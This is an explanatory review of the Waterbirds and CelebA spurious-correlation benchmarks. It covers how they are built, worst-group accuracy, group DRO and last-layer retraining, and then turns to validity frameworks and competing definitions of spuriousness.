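# Do Waterbirds, CelebA and similar benchmarks measure robustness to spurious correlations?

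## What the Waterbirds and CelebA tests are and what they claim to measure

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the data and the correct answer that holds in the training examples but that a model is not supposed to use. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most of the pictures labelled "butterfly" also show flowers, and most of those labelled "tench", a freshwater fish, show a fisherman holding the catch. A classifier can do well on these pictures by detecting flowers or fishermen, but it will then misclassify a butterfly on a wall. The flowers are the spurious feature, the butterfly is the core feature, and a rule that relies on the flowers is a shortcut. Researchers disagree about what makes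 a feature spurious, but the designers of the common tests simply choose one attribute of each image as the label and another as the spurious feature.

Many research groups have proposed mitigation methods, which are training or retraining procedures meant to reduce a model's reliance on spurious features. They need benchmarks to compare these methods. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) defines a benchmark as a dataset together with the metric used to rank methods on it. Waterbirds and CelebA are two of the most popular. Both took their present form in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), and they remain in use. For example, *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025), which introduces a newer mitigation method, reports results on both.

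### The construction of Waterbirds

Waterbirds is a set of composite images. The birds come from the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 dataset (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, split into 5,994 training and 5,794 test images, according to *Controlling Structured Output Representations from Attributes using Conditional Generative Models* (2023). Each photograph is labeled with its species and has a segmentation mask, a pixel-by-pixel outline of the bird.

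Sagawa and colleagues sorted the 200 species into two classes. They labelled a bird a waterbird if it was a seabird (albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin or tern) or what they classed as waterfowl (gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot or Pacific loon). They labelled every other bird a landbird. They then used the masks to cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a dataset of landscapes and interiors. Water backgrounds came from the Places categories "ocean" and "natural lake", and land backgrounds from "bamboo forest" and "broadleaf forest".

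Pasting the birds onto backgrounds creates the spurious correlation. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, and the other 5% of each are on the opposite background. Because the backgrounds are artificial, anyone can change the strength of the correlation with the scripts the authors released.

Sagawa and colleagues kept CUB's own test images for testing and set aside a random fifth of the training images as a validation set, which researchers use to choose settings such as the learning rate. In both sets, each class is split evenly between land and water backgrounds. The dataset card on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models, notes that the training data therefore has a different distribution from the other two sets. Sagawa and colleagues did this deliberately, because a test set with the training proportions would contain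 too few waterbirds on land to estimate accuracy on them reliably. They also wanted a stable basis for tuning the methods they were comparing. They added that in an ordinary application the validation set would probably be as skewed as the training set, which would make tuning noisier.

### The construction of CelebA

The CelebA test is built from an older, more general dataset of the same name, which contains more than 200,000 portraits of celebrities collected from the internet. Each portrait is labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as hair colour, age and gender. Sagawa and colleagues turned the dataset into a test of spurious correlations by making "Blond_Hair" the label to predict and "Male" the spurious feature. They altered no images and kept the official training, validation and test sets, so the correlation between the two attributes was already present in the photographs.

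*Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the number of images of each kind in both datasets, and its Waterbirds figures match those in *ExMap* (2024).

| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
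| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

The Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images, of which 56 show a waterbird on land. The CelebA training set has 162,770 images, of which 1,387, or a little under 1%, show blond men.

The correlations also differ in how they are spread across the classes. In Waterbirds, both classes appear against their matching backgrounds at the same rate. In CelebA, the imbalance is almost entirely in the blond class. Women make up 94% of the blond training images and 52% of the non-blond ones. Gender is therefore a strong predictor of hair colour for men, only 2% of whom are blond, but a weaker one for women, about a quarter of whom are blond. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer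 Annotations* (2023) mentions in a footnote that the Waterbirds labels contain some errors.

Two text datasets are often used alongside the image datasets. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is negation words such as "never" in the second sentence, which are common in the contradictions. In CivilComments, the model decides whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion or a race.

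### Groups and worst-group accuracy

All of these tests use groups of examples. In Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, each pair $(y, a)$ of a label $y$ and a value $a$ of the spurious feature defines a group. Waterbirds and CelebA each have four groups, from two labels and two values of the spurious feature, while MultiNLI has six. CivilComments differs because a comment can mention several identities at once. Its usual version has 16 overlapping groups, one for each combination of eight identities with the labels "toxic" and "non-toxic".

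The standard score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. For a classifier $f$ and a test set in which group $g$ has $n_g$ examples, it is

$$
\text{worst-group accuracy}(f) \;=\; \min_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \,:\, g_i = g} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i) = y_i\right],
$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its correct label, $g_i$ its group, and the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

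Worst-group accuracy can be far below average accuracy. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. On the test set, it correctly classified 99.3% of landbirds on land, 96.3% of waterbirds on water, 73.3% of landbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land, so its worst-group accuracy was 72.6%. An equivalent network for CelebA correctly classified 99.3% of non-blond men, 95.1% of non-blond women, 89.1% of blond women and 47.2% of blond men, so its worst-group accuracy was 47.2%.

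In the averages reported with these figures, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, because the Waterbirds test set is balanced and the training set is not. Later papers do the same. The Waterbirds network above has a weighted average accuracy of 97.3%, but the figure would be about 86% if every test image counted equally. The reported average therefore describes performance on data that resemble the training set, in which mismatched backgrounds are rare.

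### Ordinary training and group DRO

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that make the average error over all $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$
\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).
$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. In Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the examples in this average, so a model can get nearly all of them wrong and still come close to the minimum.

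Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces the average over all examples with the average loss of the worst group:

$$
\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \,:\, g_i = g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).
$$

The size of a group no longer matters. If the waterbirds on land have the highest average loss, they alone determine the objective. To apply this to large networks, Sagawa and colleagues devised an algorithm that keeps one weight per group. At each step it takes a training example, raises the weight of that example's group by an amount that depends on the loss, rescales the weights so that they sum to one, and then adjusts the network in proportion to that group's weight. Groups with high loss gain influence as training proceeds. The procedure requires a group label for every training example, but the finished model makes predictions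 without group labels.

### The original results

Group DRO did not work well with the usual settings. Sagawa and colleagues used networks already trained on other data: ResNet-50, a common image classifier, for the two image tasks, and the language model BERT for MultiNLI. Networks of this size can fit their training set almost perfectly. Their loss is then close to zero in every group, so minimizing the worst group's loss adds almost nothing to minimizing the average. On CelebA, ordinary training and group DRO both reached close to 100% accuracy on the worst group in training but 41.1% in testing. On Waterbirds, worst-group test accuracy was 60.0% with ordinary training and 76.9% with group DRO.

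They then used stronger regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data exactly. They raised the penalty on large parameter values from the standard 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The networks could no longer fit all the training data, and the choice of objective began to matter. Ordinary training fit the rare groups poorly, and its worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on CelebA, while group DRO's rose to 84.6% and 86.7%. Stopping training after a single pass through the data had a similar effect, and group DRO reached 86.0% and 88.3%.

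Small groups are easier to memorize, so low training loss on them is a poor guide to low test loss. A further adjustment therefore added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant chosen on the validation set, so that training gave more weight to smaller groups. This raised the strongly regularized model's score from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

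For their main comparison they searched over regularization strengths and stopping times for each method and kept the model that did best on the validation set. They also included upweighting, a simpler remedy in which training draws examples from every group with equal probability. The worst-group accuracies, in per cent, were these:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
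| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Average accuracy fell slightly, from 97.0% with ordinary training to 93.5% with group DRO on Waterbirds, and from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA.

Sagawa and colleagues also tested the case where the researcher does not know the spurious feature exactly. On CelebA they withheld the attribute "Male" and instead gave the algorithm "Wearing Lipstick" and four distractor attributes, such as "Smiling" and "Eyeglasses". Combined with hair colour, these five attributes made 64 groups. The resulting model reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% for the model given the right attribute and 37.8% for ordinary training under the same penalty.

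### Last-layer retraining

Group labels for a whole training set are expensive, so much of the later work aims to use fewer. *Just Train Twice*, for instance, trains one model normally, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra weight on them. It needs group labels only on the validation set, to choose its settings.

Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting (DFR), is based on their tests of what a network learns from ordinary training. They trained a ResNet-50 on their own version of Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the normal test images and 93.7% on the same birds against a plain grey background. When they removed every mismatched image from the training set, the network scored 38.4% on the normal images and 94% on the grey ones. They concluded that the network had learned to recognize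 the birds nearly as well as if there had been no spurious correlation, and that the low worst-group accuracy came from how its final layer combined evidence from the bird with evidence from the background.

The method follows directly. A network such as ResNet-50 turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers, its features, and a final layer computes the prediction as a weighted sum of them. DFR has these steps:

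1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Discard the final layer and leave everything before it as it is.
3. Take a group-balanced set of held-out images: all the validation images from the smallest group, and an equal number drawn at random from each of the others. For Waterbirds this comes to about 500 images.
4. Fit a new final layer on these images by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
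5. Repeat the fit ten times with different random draws and average the weights.

The background no longer predicts the bird in the balanced images, so giving it weight does not help the new layer classify them. DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, compared with 74.9% and 46.9% for the ordinary networks it started from. These results are close to group DRO's and took a small fraction of the computation.

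### From a score to a conclusion

Telling gulls from sparrows pasted onto forest backgrounds has no practical use in itself. Researchers care about the scores because of what they infer from them, and that inference has several steps.

The first claim is that higher worst-group accuracy means less reliance on the spurious feature. The design of Waterbirds makes this claim plausible. A classifier that used only the background would be right on every waterbird on water and every landbird on land, and wrong on all the others, so its worst-group accuracy would be zero. One that used only the bird would do equally well on either background. Real models fall between the two, and worst-group accuracy is supposed to show where. Sagawa and colleagues reasoned this way when they concluded that group DRO "can prevent models from learning pre-specified spurious correlations".

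The next step is to generalize from one trained model to the method that produced it. If group DRO or DFR reduces reliance on backgrounds in Waterbirds and on gender in CelebA, it should do the same for other features in other data, and the method with the higher score should be the better choice in general. Bell and colleagues write that the field's benchmarks ultimately inform decisions about which method is best. Kirichenko and colleagues drew the wider conclusion and gave some direct support for it by applying DFR to networks trained on ImageNet. When images combined one object's shape with another's surface texture, a standard network classified them by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining the last layer on images without informative textures raised this to 34.0%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.0% to 65.1%.

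The last step is the inference that better methods will lead to fewer failures in use, and it is the reason the tests exist. Kirichenko and colleagues describe as especially alarming the case of neural networks that were trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in the scans. Bell and colleagues cite hate-speech detectors that responded to dialect and so produced a disproportionate share of false alarms. A practitioner who picks a method because it did well on Waterbirds expects it to make such failures rarer. Such scores could also come to matter in law. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, model a regulator who admits a provider to the market only if some measured quantity exceeds a threshold, and name worst-case subgroup performance as one such quantity.

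### Construct and convergent validity

Social scientists have long had a vocabulary for such inferences, because they cannot directly observe much of what they study. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought that vocabulary into research on algorithmic fairness, and from there it spread to the study of benchmarks. A construct is an abstraction, such as socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness. An operationalization is a rule for inferring the construct from things that can be observed. For example, a researcher might infer socioeconomic status from income, or a teacher's effectiveness from pupils' test scores. Every operationalization relies on assumptions and may fail to match the construct.

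Reliability and construct validity help to expose a mismatch. Reliability means that repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Jacobs and Wallach cite a respected New York teacher whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, a jump that is hard to explain by a change in teaching. Construct validity means that a score measures the property it is said to measure. They stress that this is always a matter of degree and that a case for it needs several kinds of evidence.

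For Waterbirds, the construct is the ability of a method to keep models from relying on spurious features, and the operationalization is worst-group accuracy on 5,794 composite images. Several of the aspects of validity that Jacobs and Wallach distinguish carry over easily:

- Content validity requires that the test cover the whole of the construct and nothing foreign to it. Waterbirds would lack it if its images and groups failed to represent the problem of spurious correlations.
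- Discriminant validity requires that the score not follow some other property. A score that mainly reflected how well a network recognizes birds in general would lack it.
- Predictive validity requires that the score predict related facts outside the test, such as how often a model fails after deployment.
- Convergent validity requires agreement with other measurements of the same construct. If Waterbirds and CelebA both measure robustness to spurious correlations, then methods that do well on one should tend to do well on the other.

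Bell and colleagues applied convergent validity to benchmarks of spurious correlations because there is no independent record of how robust each method is. They propose that a valid benchmark should agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones. They count two benchmarks as similar if the spurious correlation makes their tasks difficult to a similar degree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) has since applied the same framework to the use of language models to grade other language models' output.

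Agreement between tests is good evidence only if we have a separate reason to trust them. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS uses arrests as a proxy for crimes. Its scores would probably correlate well with those of other programs that use arrests, and this agreement would hide their shared flaw.

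## What papers mean when they call a feature spurious

In statistics, a correlation between two variables is spurious if it does not come from one affecting the other. It can arise by chance, or because a third variable influences both. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) uses the moon as an example. Its phase affects both the tides and the amount of light at night, so the two are correlated, but changing the tide would not make the night brighter. This spurious correlation is stable, so a model that predicted the tides from a light meter might do fairly well.

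A common test of causation is to change one variable and see whether the other changes too. Machine-learning researchers can rarely do this because their data are a fixed record of the world. Waterbirds is an exception, since its designers chose each background according to the label. The background therefore had no influence on the label.

CelebA is harder to classify because nobody assigned hair colours to the people in the photographs. The correlation between gender and hair colour could come from the choice of celebrities or from men and women dyeing their hair at different rates. In the second case, gender has some causal influence on hair colour, so the correlation is not wholly spurious in the statistical sense.

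### A survey of how papers use the word

Bell and Wang studied how published papers justify calling a correlation spurious. They searched Semantic Scholar for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and kept the 713 papers that had at least one citation and a freely available PDF. In a first round, they drew 200 at random, discarded irrelevant papers and weak preprints, and were left with 49. They added 16 frequently cited papers from the bibliographies. Each of them coded these 65 papers independently, then they compared readings and agreed on a list of categories. In a second round, they and an assistant screened the other 513 papers, applied the categories to the 222 that qualified, and found no reasons that required a new category.

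They call the categories "pragmatic frames" because they are ways of judging a correlation by what it does in practice. A paper can use several frames, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Reason for calling a correlation spurious | Papers (of 287) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability: it does not hold in unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance: it has nothing to do with the task | 104 | 36% |
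| Harmfulness: relying on it does social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness: a person doing the task would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| A causal definition | 12 | 4% |

The exact shares depend on the search terms and the coders' judgement. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists "group robustness" and "dataset biases" among other names for the problem, and Bell and Wang did not search for these. The relevance and generalizability categories also overlap, since many papers call a feature irrelevant because it stops predicting the label in other data. The finding that causal definitions are rare is firmer, because it does not depend on how the coders separated the other four categories.

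### The four frames and the objections to them

Sometimes all four frames lead to the same conclusion, as with the pneumonia detectors that relied on a hospital's metal token. The token has nothing to do with the lungs, its position differs in other hospitals, a doctor would not diagnose from it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt a patient. Bell and Wang argue that these are four different faults, and that each frame depends on something the papers usually leave out.

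Whether a feature is relevant depends on the task. For ImageNet pictures labelled "tench", researchers treat only the fish as relevant, because ImageNet has classes for "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but none for "angler" or "person". Bell and Wang object that this judgement is based on the available labels and not on the picture, which shows a person posing proudly with a catch.

Papers that call a correlation spurious because it doesn't generalize rarely specify which other data it must hold in. No correlation holds in every possible dataset, so requiring that would make every correlation spurious. A phrase such as "natural distribution shift" could refer to new photographs from another city or from another continent, and a correlation might hold in one but not the other.

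Anyone who faults a model for not working as people do needs an account of how people work. Psychologists have mostly studied people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and some findings about visual perception differ substantially in other societies. Bell and Wang add that it may not be desirable for a model to work as people do. Developers of medical systems often want their systems to outperform doctors, and a system that works differently might avoid some human errors.

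The harmfulness frame requires deciding how a model should represent the world. Most nurses are women, so an image generator that draws nearly every nurse as a woman reflects a real and stable correlation, but critics could still reasonably say it reinforces a stereotype. A similar problem arises in CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments. Minority groups are frequent targets of online abuse, but a filter that learns this will also penalize harmless comments that mention them.

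### The frames applied to Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues gave more than one of these reasons for calling a feature spurious. They defined spurious correlations as "misleading heuristics that work for most training examples but do not always hold", a definition based on generalizability. They chose the groups from prior knowledge of what a model should not rely on. For CelebA, they also cited the danger that models learn associations with demographic information such as gender and ethnicity.

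Whether the background in Waterbirds is relevant depends on what "waterbird" means. In ordinary usage, a waterbird is one that lives on or around water, so habitat is part of the definition. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that uses Waterbirds as its running example, notes that real waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do. It calls such a correlation "world-induced", as opposed to "sampling-induced" correlations, which come from how people collect data. If the task were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one. The survey treats the task as classifying birds by their own characteristics, so a landbird pictured in front of a lake still counts as a landbird.

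However, a script chose the backgrounds of the composite images in Waterbirds, so an image's background is no evidence of where that particular bird lives. The background of an ordinary photograph is evidence of habitat, which birdwatchers use as a clue, especially when the bird is distant or blurred. A method that teaches a model to ignore the background is right for the composites but could discard useful evidence in ordinary photographs.

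The two datasets also differ under the generalizability frame. The percentages below come from the group counts given earlier. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes another mitigation method, lists the same training counts.

| Share of images with the label | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds among birds on water | 85% | 22% |
| Waterbirds among birds on land | 1.6% | 22% |
| Blond people among women | 24% | 20% |
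| Blond people among men | 2.0% | 2.3% |

A common version of the generalizability frame counts a correlation as spurious if it holds in the training data but not in the test data. The correlation between background and bird type in Waterbirds is spurious by this criterion, because background strongly predicts bird type in training but is useless for predicting it in the balanced test set. The correlation between gender and hair colour in CelebA is not spurious by this criterion, because gender predicts hair colour almost as well in the test set as in training.

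The correlation between hair colour and gender in CelebA becomes a problem only because models are judged by their accuracy on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues wanted models that perform well on any mixture of the groups, and the worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group. This meets Bell and Wang's demand that researchers specify the data on which a model must work. But the mixtures include a population made up only of blond men, and whether a hair-colour classifier needs to work on such a population is a matter of judgement.

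The shortcuts available to a model also differ. A rule based only on the background classifies 95% of the Waterbirds training images correctly. CelebA has no comparable rule, because most women in the dataset, like most men, are not blond. The best a rule can do with gender alone is to label everyone non-blond, which is right for 85% of the training images but ignores gender. A model can gain from gender in CelebA only by combining it with evidence from the hair, for instance by labeling a doubtful case blond if the person is a woman.

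Harm is not an issue in Waterbirds. The correlation in CelebA involves a sensitive attribute, but Bell and Wang consider it unlikely to cause significant representational harm, which is harm from how a system portrays a group. They treat unequal error rates as a separate kind of harm, and these do occur in CelebA. The ordinary network described earlier was right almost twice as often for blond women as for blond men. Mistaking a man's hair colour has few consequences in itself, so the test matters mainly as a stand-in for tasks where such a gap would be serious.

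### Formal definitions

*The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Ye and colleagues, defines a spurious correlation as an association between a label and an attribute that is "non-predictive" of that label. The attribute must also occur with more than one label. Read literally, the first condition fails for the Waterbirds training set, where the background predicts the label very well. "Non-predictive" could instead mean that the attribute does not predict the label in some other, unbiased data. The Waterbirds test set would then meet the condition, but the CelebA test set would not.

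*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* criticizes this definition because it makes spuriousness depend on the strength of the correlation. If every photograph of a waterbird carried the photographer's signature and no photograph of a landbird did, the signature would predict the label perfectly, but a model that relied on it would still be taking a shortcut. The requirement that a feature occur with more than one label has the same weakness. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained without any mismatched images, each background occurred with only one label and so no longer met the requirement, yet worst-group accuracy fell sharply.

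*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* instead defines spurious correlations by starting from a set of features relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Any correlation between the label and a feature outside this set is spurious, regardless of its strength. This definition covers both image datasets, but only once someone has decided which features are relevant. It puts the relevance frame into mathematical notation without answering Bell and Wang's objection.

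#### Informativeness and invariance

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, compares two criteria that do not refer to relevance. Gardner and colleagues (2021) proposed the first, under which any single feature of a text is spurious if it carries information about the label, because context can always reverse a word's meaning. The second is a causal criterion called counterfactual invariance, which holds when changing the feature would never change the label.

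Eisenstein shows with an invented set of restaurant reviews that neither criterion implies the other. Each review names a dish and then praises or criticizes it. The grammar that generates the reviews produces favourable reviews of pizza and unfavourable reviews of sushi with probability $(1+\alpha)/4$ each, and the two opposite combinations with probability $(1-\alpha)/4$ each. It follows that

$$
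P(\text{favourable} \mid \text{pizza}) = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}.
$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, 95% of pizza reviews are favourable, the same rate at which backgrounds match birds in Waterbirds. The word "pizza" is then highly informative, but replacing it with "sushi" would not change whether the review is favourable, so the correlation is spurious in the classical sense.

A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. Suppose half of all reviews contain a negation, in equal proportions among favourable and unfavourable ones. "Delicious" then appears as often in unfavourable reviews ("wasn't delicious") as in favourable ones, and so does "wasn't". Neither word alone carries information about the label, but changing either would reverse it. Such perfect balance is very unlikely in real text, so almost every word is somewhat informative, and informativeness alone cannot separate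 harmful correlations from harmless ones.

Eisenstein concludes that researchers should focus on features that help predict the label even though changing them would not change it. Such correlations are fragile because topics and opinions vary in frequency between sources more than words vary in meaning. Identifying these correlations requires knowledge of the subject, and he argues that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without that knowledge.

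The background in Waterbirds fits this description exactly. It helps predict the label in training, and pasting a bird onto a different scene doesn't change its species. Gender in CelebA fits less well. The label "blond" describes the hair, so it should not depend on the person's gender. But no single edit changes a person's gender in a photograph and leaves everything else alone. An editor would have to decide whether to alter the face, the make-up, the clothes or the length of the hair.

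#### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

Text datasets raise another difficulty, because a model may need a feature that is called spurious to make the right prediction. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, contrast a director's name in a film review with the word "not". Replacing "Spielberg" with another name does not affect whether the review is favourable, so a model should ignore the name. But a model has to take "not" into account to judge a sentence correctly, and it goes wrong only when it relies on that word alone, for instance by treating every sentence with a negation as a contradiction.

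They express the difference with two probabilities. Let $Y(\cdot)$ be the label an example would have had after a change to feature $X_i$. The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) of the value $x_i$ for the label $y$ are

$$
\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \,\big|\, X_i = x_i,\, Y = y\big),
$$

$$
\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \,\big|\, X_i \neq x_i,\, Y \neq y\big),
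$$

averaged over the rest of the input. PN is high if taking the feature away would usually change the label, and PS is high if adding the feature would usually produce it. Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as $1 - \mathrm{PS}$. The director's name has low PN and low PS, while "not" has high PN and low PS. Both count as spurious, but only the name is irrelevant.

By this measure, the background in Waterbirds is irrelevant, since changing it never alters the label. The same holds for gender in CelebA, as far as anyone can specify what changing it means. But the negation words in MultiNLI are necessary. A model should therefore score well on the image tests by ignoring the spurious feature, and on MultiNLI by using it properly. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the definition, applied strictly, makes nearly every feature spurious, because context can modify the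 effect of almost any feature. In practice, someone has to decide how much spuriousness is too much, and people have to label altered examples to estimate the probabilities.

Their experiments show that the distinction affects what a test measures. They trained RoBERTa-large, a language model, on versions of MultiNLI with two spurious features. One was a double exclamation mark they had added, and the other was a high overlap between the words of the two sentences, which is a necessary feature. They split the examples by the value of the feature, balanced the labels within each part, trained on one part and tested on the other. Accuracy was about the same on both parts for the exclamation marks but differed widely for word overlap, although the training data contained no correlation between overlap and label. They attribute this difference to the skills each part requires. The label of a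 pair with high overlap may depend on the meaning of a single word, while pairs with low overlap may require knowledge of the world.

This makes worst-group accuracy harder to interpret. A model can do worse on one group because it relies on a shortcut or because that group's examples are harder, and the score does not separate the two. Joshi and colleagues also compared results on sentence pairs with high overlap whose first sentence does not imply the second. RoBERTa-large was right on 93.6% of those drawn from MultiNLI and 56.2% of those in HANS, a purpose-built test set. The HANS examples also require the model to handle the passive voice and words such as "probably", which are rare in the MultiNLI examples, so part of the drop may come from these constructions and not from reliance on overlap. This evidence covers only language tasks and does not show whether the image groups differ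 in difficulty.

### When removing a spurious feature costs accuracy

Much work on mitigation assumes that removing the spurious feature improves a model. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) examines when this is true. Earlier work had given two reasons why removal can lower accuracy. The core features may be too noisy to determine the label, as with the blurred bird, or the removal may damage them. Khani and Liang assume in their theory that neither problem is present and find that accuracy can still fall.

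Their simplest example is a linear model with two core features, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The true label is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, and the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$, so it adds no information beyond the core features. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the model uses the one with the smallest sum of squares, as large networks tend to do under standard training.

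1. Without the spurious feature, the model gives $z_1$ a weight of 2 and $z_2$ a weight of 0, so it predicts $2z_1$.
2. With the spurious feature, it can fit the example with a weight of 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$. The sum of squares is 2 instead of 4, so it prefers this solution.
3. Substituting for $s$ turns the second model's prediction into $2z_1 + \alpha z_2$.

The training example contains no information about $z_2$, so neither model can learn its effect. The first model's estimate is 0, the second's is $\alpha$, and the true effect is 2. The second model, which has the spurious feature, is therefore more accurate whenever $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 4.

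For the general case, let $\theta^\star$ be the true weights of the core features in the label, and $\beta^\star$ their weights in the spurious feature. The matrix $\Pi$ projects onto the directions in which the training data vary, and $\Gamma = (I-\Pi)\Sigma(I-\Pi)$ describes how the test data vary in all other directions, where $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$ on the test data. Four numbers then compare the two sets of weights, in the directions seen in training and in the new ones:

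$$
c_{\text{seen}} = \theta^{\star\top}\Pi\beta^\star,\quad
b_{\text{seen}} = \beta^{\star\top}\Pi\beta^\star,\quad
c_{\text{new}} = \theta^{\star\top}\Gamma\beta^\star,\quad
b_{\text{new}} = \beta^{\star\top}\Gamma\beta^\star.
$$

The model gives the spurious feature a weight of $c_{\text{seen}}/(1+b_{\text{seen}})$. Keeping the feature gives the lower error exactly when $c_{\text{seen}}$ and $c_{\text{new}}$ have the same sign and

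$$
\frac{|c_{\text{seen}}|}{1+b_{\text{seen}}} < \frac{2\,|c_{\text{new}}|}{b_{\text{new}}}.
$$

The first condition requires the spurious feature to relate to the label in the same direction in the unseen part of the data as in the seen part. The second limits the weight the model places on the spurious feature. Both conditions depend on the core features as well as on the spurious feature and the label. Khani and Liang prove that balancing the data, so that the spurious feature and the label are independent in training and testing, does not determine whether removing the spurious feature helps.

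They also ran an experiment on CelebA, with lipstick as the label and earrings as the spurious feature. They trained small networks on 1,000 labelled photographs, with or without the earring attribute as an extra input, and averaged the accuracies over 50 runs.

| Group | Share of images | With earring attribute | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lipstick, no earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
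| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Lipstick and earrings | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All images | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the attribute raised worst-group accuracy by about 26 percentage points but lowered accuracy for two groups that make up two thirds of the images. The earrings remained in the photographs, so the experiment removed a clear signal of the feature but not every trace of it. The gap between the two models may shrink with more data, as it did in a similar experiment with handwritten digits.

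In a further test, Khani and Liang treated hair colour as a second spurious feature. Removing it made the networks rely more on earrings, and accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. The standard CelebA benchmark uses the same photographs but makes hair colour the label, so whether hair colour is spurious depends on the task the researchers chose.

### The objection to CelebA's gender label

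Bell and colleagues argue that researchers should not use CelebA for benchmarking at all. They say that its gender label, for which an outside annotator assigned each person one of two genders, makes the test reinforce views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. They cite *The Misgendering Machines*, a 2018 paper by Keyes on automatic gender recognition. They treat whether the benchmark is acceptable as a separate question from whether it is valid, and they include CelebA in their own analysis.

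Their objection is to sorting people into two categories by appearance, and it would apply even if the classifier made no errors. This is compatible with Bell and Wang's view that a classifier does little representational harm by linking blond hair with women. Samuel Bell is an author of both papers.

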